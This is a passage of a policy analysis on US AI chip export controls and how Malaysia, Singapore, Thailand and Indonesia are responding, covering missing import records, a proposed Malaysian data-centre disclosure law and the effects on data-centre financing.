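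Some in Malaysia seem to think the American ban on the seven companies is only temporary, a belief Ismail (2026) reported on 30 November in *Larangan AS berhubung tujuh syarikat dipercayai sementara*. That looks optimistic, because entries on the Entity List have no expiry date and companies normally have to persuade US officials to remove them.

Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth RM233 billion (about $57 billion). But he said it would not agree to conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. The November rule doesn't impose such conditions. A Chinese company can still own a data centre in Johor, though it will struggle to get American AI chips for it. Anwar can therefore keep his promise and still tell operators to follow the rule.

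His remarks may also have been meant to reassure Beijing. China has threatened countermeasures over the US rule, but there is no public sign that it has taken any against Malaysia for cooperating. It would have reasons to hold back, since Chinese companies still use a lot of ordinary computing capacity in Johor that the rule doesn't affect.

### The records Malaysia lacks

On 1 December, Johari complained that Malaysia didn't know who was importing the chips and asked Washington to "give us a list." CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of chip customers.

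Malaysia does not license imports of AI chips, which makes smuggling harder to detect. It also does not require data centres to disclose their end users, which makes it hard to know whether a Chinese company is renting more computing power than the US rule allows without a licence.

Most of the missing information does exist, but different organisations hold it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it may not show |
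|---|---|---|
| Import declarations | Malaysian customs | Which chips are inside a server |
| Sales and warranty records | Nvidia, server makers and resellers | Later sales inside Malaysia |
| Electricity readings | The utility and the data centre operator | What the electricity is used for |
| Rental contracts | Cloud providers and their customers | A customer's hidden parent company |
| Export licences and monthly reports | BIS | Most sales before 19 November 2026 |

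Johari probably understated how much Malaysia could find out by itself. Bloomberg used customs records to work out how much Nvidia hardware Speedmatrix had imported, and Malaysian officials should be able to do at least as well with their own records. A complete list would be harder to produce, because customs categories for servers also include many machines without controlled chips. Somebody would have to check model numbers for thousands of shipments.

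The United States may not have a complete list either. Until November it enforced no general licence requirement for Malaysian-owned or American-owned data centres in Malaysia, so BIS would have no licence applications for most of those sales. Many of the servers also went directly from factories in Asia without passing through American customs. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia what Megaspeed had bought. Malaysia could ask Nvidia for the same kind of information, and Nvidia would find it hard to refuse a country whose data centres buy so many of its chips.

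BIS will have better records from now on, but Malaysia would need American permission to see them. The News International says the names would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry. However, US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential, so the two governments seem more likely to exchange the information privately.

The most useful list would include serial numbers. Bloomberg used a serial number to trace the Blackwell rack in Shanghai to its manufacturer. With serial numbers, Malaysian inspectors could check that the servers a company bought were still in its data centre, and customs could identify the first buyer of a server it seized at the airport. With only company names, inspectors would know which addresses to visit but would have to rely on the owner to tell them how many servers should be there.

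Even a perfect import list would not identify the end users. To identify them, Malaysia would need to see rental contracts or require providers to report their customers.

### The proposed law on data centres

Malaysia is considering a law that would fill part of the first gap. Johari announced it on 12 November, saying companies applying to build data centres would have to disclose their operators, their locations and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) they were bringing in. The aim was to make sure companies imported restricted chips for use in Malaysia and did not re-export them.

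Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, which cites the Malay Mail, describes a broader law that would require data centre operators to disclose both their chip imports and their electricity use. The government would compare the two, because a site that had declared thousands of chips but used little power might have sent some elsewhere.

This check would work best against large-scale smuggling. A data centre in Johor that declared 10,000 B200s would draw about 21 megawatts when busy, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the network and cooling. If the meter showed only 8 megawatts month after month, officials would have good reason to visit. But if the owner sold 500 of the chips to a smuggler, the load would fall by only about one megawatt. Ordinary changes in demand could easily hide that, since lightly used chips draw much less power.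 Those 500 chips would be worth about $35 million at legal prices, more than everything Malaysian customs is known to have seized under the permit rule.

Tom's Hardware makes a similar criticism, noting that chips vary in how much power they use and citing the lack of physical audits. An owner could also replace the missing AI chips with other equipment that draws the same power. Officials would need to count servers as well as read meters. Neither method would have caught the two shipments at Kuala Lumpur airport if, as seems likely, the servers had never been in a Malaysian data centre.

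The law's coverage also depends on who has to make the disclosures. If it applies only to new applicants, as Reuters' account suggests, it could miss the 117 projects Malaysia has already approved. If the duty falls on developers, it could also miss chips at new sites, because tenants often bring their own servers and may install more of them years after the building opens. To cover a tenant like Speedmatrix, the law would have to apply to whoever imports or owns the chips.

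Neither account mentions the disclosure of end users. Under ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani, an official could know who operated the building and exactly how many chips it held without learning that ByteDance was using them. If the final bill also omits end-user disclosure, it will help Malaysia enforce its own permit rule much more than it helps the United States limit remote access.

The law is also expected to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. The proposal predates the scandal and addresses a separate problem, which is companies tying up power that others could use. Johari had told parliament about it by 15 October, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026).

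By 5 December the law was still a proposal, with no published bill that would settle these questions. Malaysia may not need to wait for one, because it already controls some imports through ministerial orders under its customs law and could probably require a licence for AI chips in the same way. That would be quicker than passing a new act, but it would delay deliveries to law-abiding data centres.

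### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

The other three governments have announced less, and none is known to have introduced a new chip control since 10 November.

| Country | First known official statement after the scandal | New measures since then |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 10 November: Speedmatrix is not under investigation | Customs checks, a review of re-exports, a proposed law and a warning about seven companies |
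| Singapore | 12 November: account of its Megaspeed inquiry | More charges in the server fraud case, but no known new rule |
| Thailand | 17 November: central bank expects a limited impact | No known rule or inquiry |
| Indonesia | By 19 November: government is reviewing the effects | Three measures announced on 27 November |

**Singapore** was already investigating Megaspeed, so it had the least need for a new announcement. It has promised to continue the investigation and has not publicly changed its view that its existing laws are adequate.

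**Thailand** responded to the US rule mainly by calming investors. On 17 November Chayawadee Chai-anant, an assistant governor of the central bank, said the impact should be limited if Thai businesses could meet the American requirements and clarify their investments, according to KSEV Radio's *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. She expected some effect on future data centres and said the bank would talk to businesses before assessing the impact more fully.

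The commerce ministry said the next day that the rule was not a ban and that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States, according to the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). That figure offers little reassurance, because most Nvidia chips are made in Asia and US rules still cover them. Thailand could import no chips from the United States and still depend on American licences. The ministry planned to ask Washington about the criteria and exemptions.

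Thailand's Board of Investment made a better argument on 19 November, when it said the country's main digital investors were American, according to a second Bangkokbiznews report. American companies don't need a licence under the five-country requirement, so their Thai projects can go ahead if Nvidia and the server makers deliver. The finance ministry expected chips to arrive somewhat later but thought the rule would help bring order to Thailand's data centres, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026).

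Thai officials responding to the November rule talked mainly about investment, and no Thai permit rule like Malaysia's has come to light. Thailand has nonetheless been linked to chip diversion. Smugglers in the Florida case allegedly used it as a route to China, and the leaked US draft of July 2025 named it alongside Malaysia. The News International reports that at least one of Megaspeed's blacklisted affiliates is in Thailand.

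**Indonesia** was reviewing the possible effects of the US chip export curbs by 19 November, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reported that communications and digital minister Meutya Hafid said on 27 November that the government had prepared three measures in response. No Indonesian inquiry into past shipments is publicly known.

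There would be something to investigate in Indonesia, because Megaspeed also imported Nvidia chips there and allegedly supplied data centres in the country that appeared to serve Chinese customers. One of the blacklisted companies, PT Megaspeed International, is probably Indonesian. The News International says it is registered in Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company.

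In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged remote access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought. That is roughly seven times the new US limit. Like ByteDance's rentals in Malaysia, the arrangement is not evidence of smuggling.

### Falling shares, paused loans and held shipments

The first clear economic damage came before the US rule. YTL Power, the Malaysian company whose data centre business has been linked to Megaspeed, lost RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion) of its market value between 10 and 13 November, Teoh reports. That was an eighth of the total. Investors were trying to estimate how much of YTL's capacity Megaspeed used, and one analyst wondered whether YTL could enforce its contracts and find replacement customers.

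Banking executives told The Straits Times that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. It is unclear whether they meant half the deals by number or by value, and the estimate comes from a few bankers speaking in a difficult week. But an executive at a local investment bank gave a plausible reason for lenders' caution: "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

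Since then, the US rule has removed some of the uncertainty for data centres with American tenants, which don't need licences for their chips. It is bad news for projects that rely on Chinese tenants, and those with other foreign tenants must wait to see how BIS handles applications. The bankers' single figure could soon hide large differences in projects' prospects.

*Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* (Almira, 2026) reported on 27 November that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to Indonesia and other Southeast Asian countries. *Indonesia Masuk Daftar Penundaan Pengiriman Chip Nvidia, Apa Penyebabnya?* (Alfianto, 2026) attributed the delay to the new US rule and said it affected Indonesia and three neighbours, presumably Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If the hold includes servers for American companies, it goes further than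 the rule requires, and the Thai Board of Investment's confidence may be premature.

In Thailand, the expected costs are mostly administrative so far. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) cites an industry source who said data centres would have to spend more on checking who owned their customers and who ultimately used the chips, and would need new verification systems and staff who understood foreign regulations. The source also expected some projects to be delayed or revised, especially those that depended on Chinese technology companies, but gave no estimate of the cost. Server hosting without advanced AI chips should continue normally.

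Thailand's direct exposure to the chip controls is limited, and the larger risk is losing Chinese customers for data centres it has yet to build, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026). Planned investment in these centres is worth more than $20 billion. Bangkok's data centres already had a vacancy rate of 23.3% in the first half of 2026, so they have less room than Johor's to lose tenants.

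Banks elsewhere in the region may also be exposed. On 3 December, Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) put the China-linked share of Southeast Asian data centre capacity at roughly 32 to 63%. The range is too wide to judge much about any one bank's exposure, and a Chinese-owned building full of American servers carries a very different risk from a Singaporean building that rents AI chips to ByteDance.

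A bank's losses would also depend on its borrower's contracts with customers. DayOne's long contracts, under which customers pay even for capacity they don't use, give its lenders some protection if a Chinese customer can no longer get AI chips. A bank that lent money for the chips themselves would need the cloud provider to find another customer quickly. So far that looks possible, since Malaysian data centre companies say demand still exceeds supply and rental prices for the B300 have fallen only slightly.
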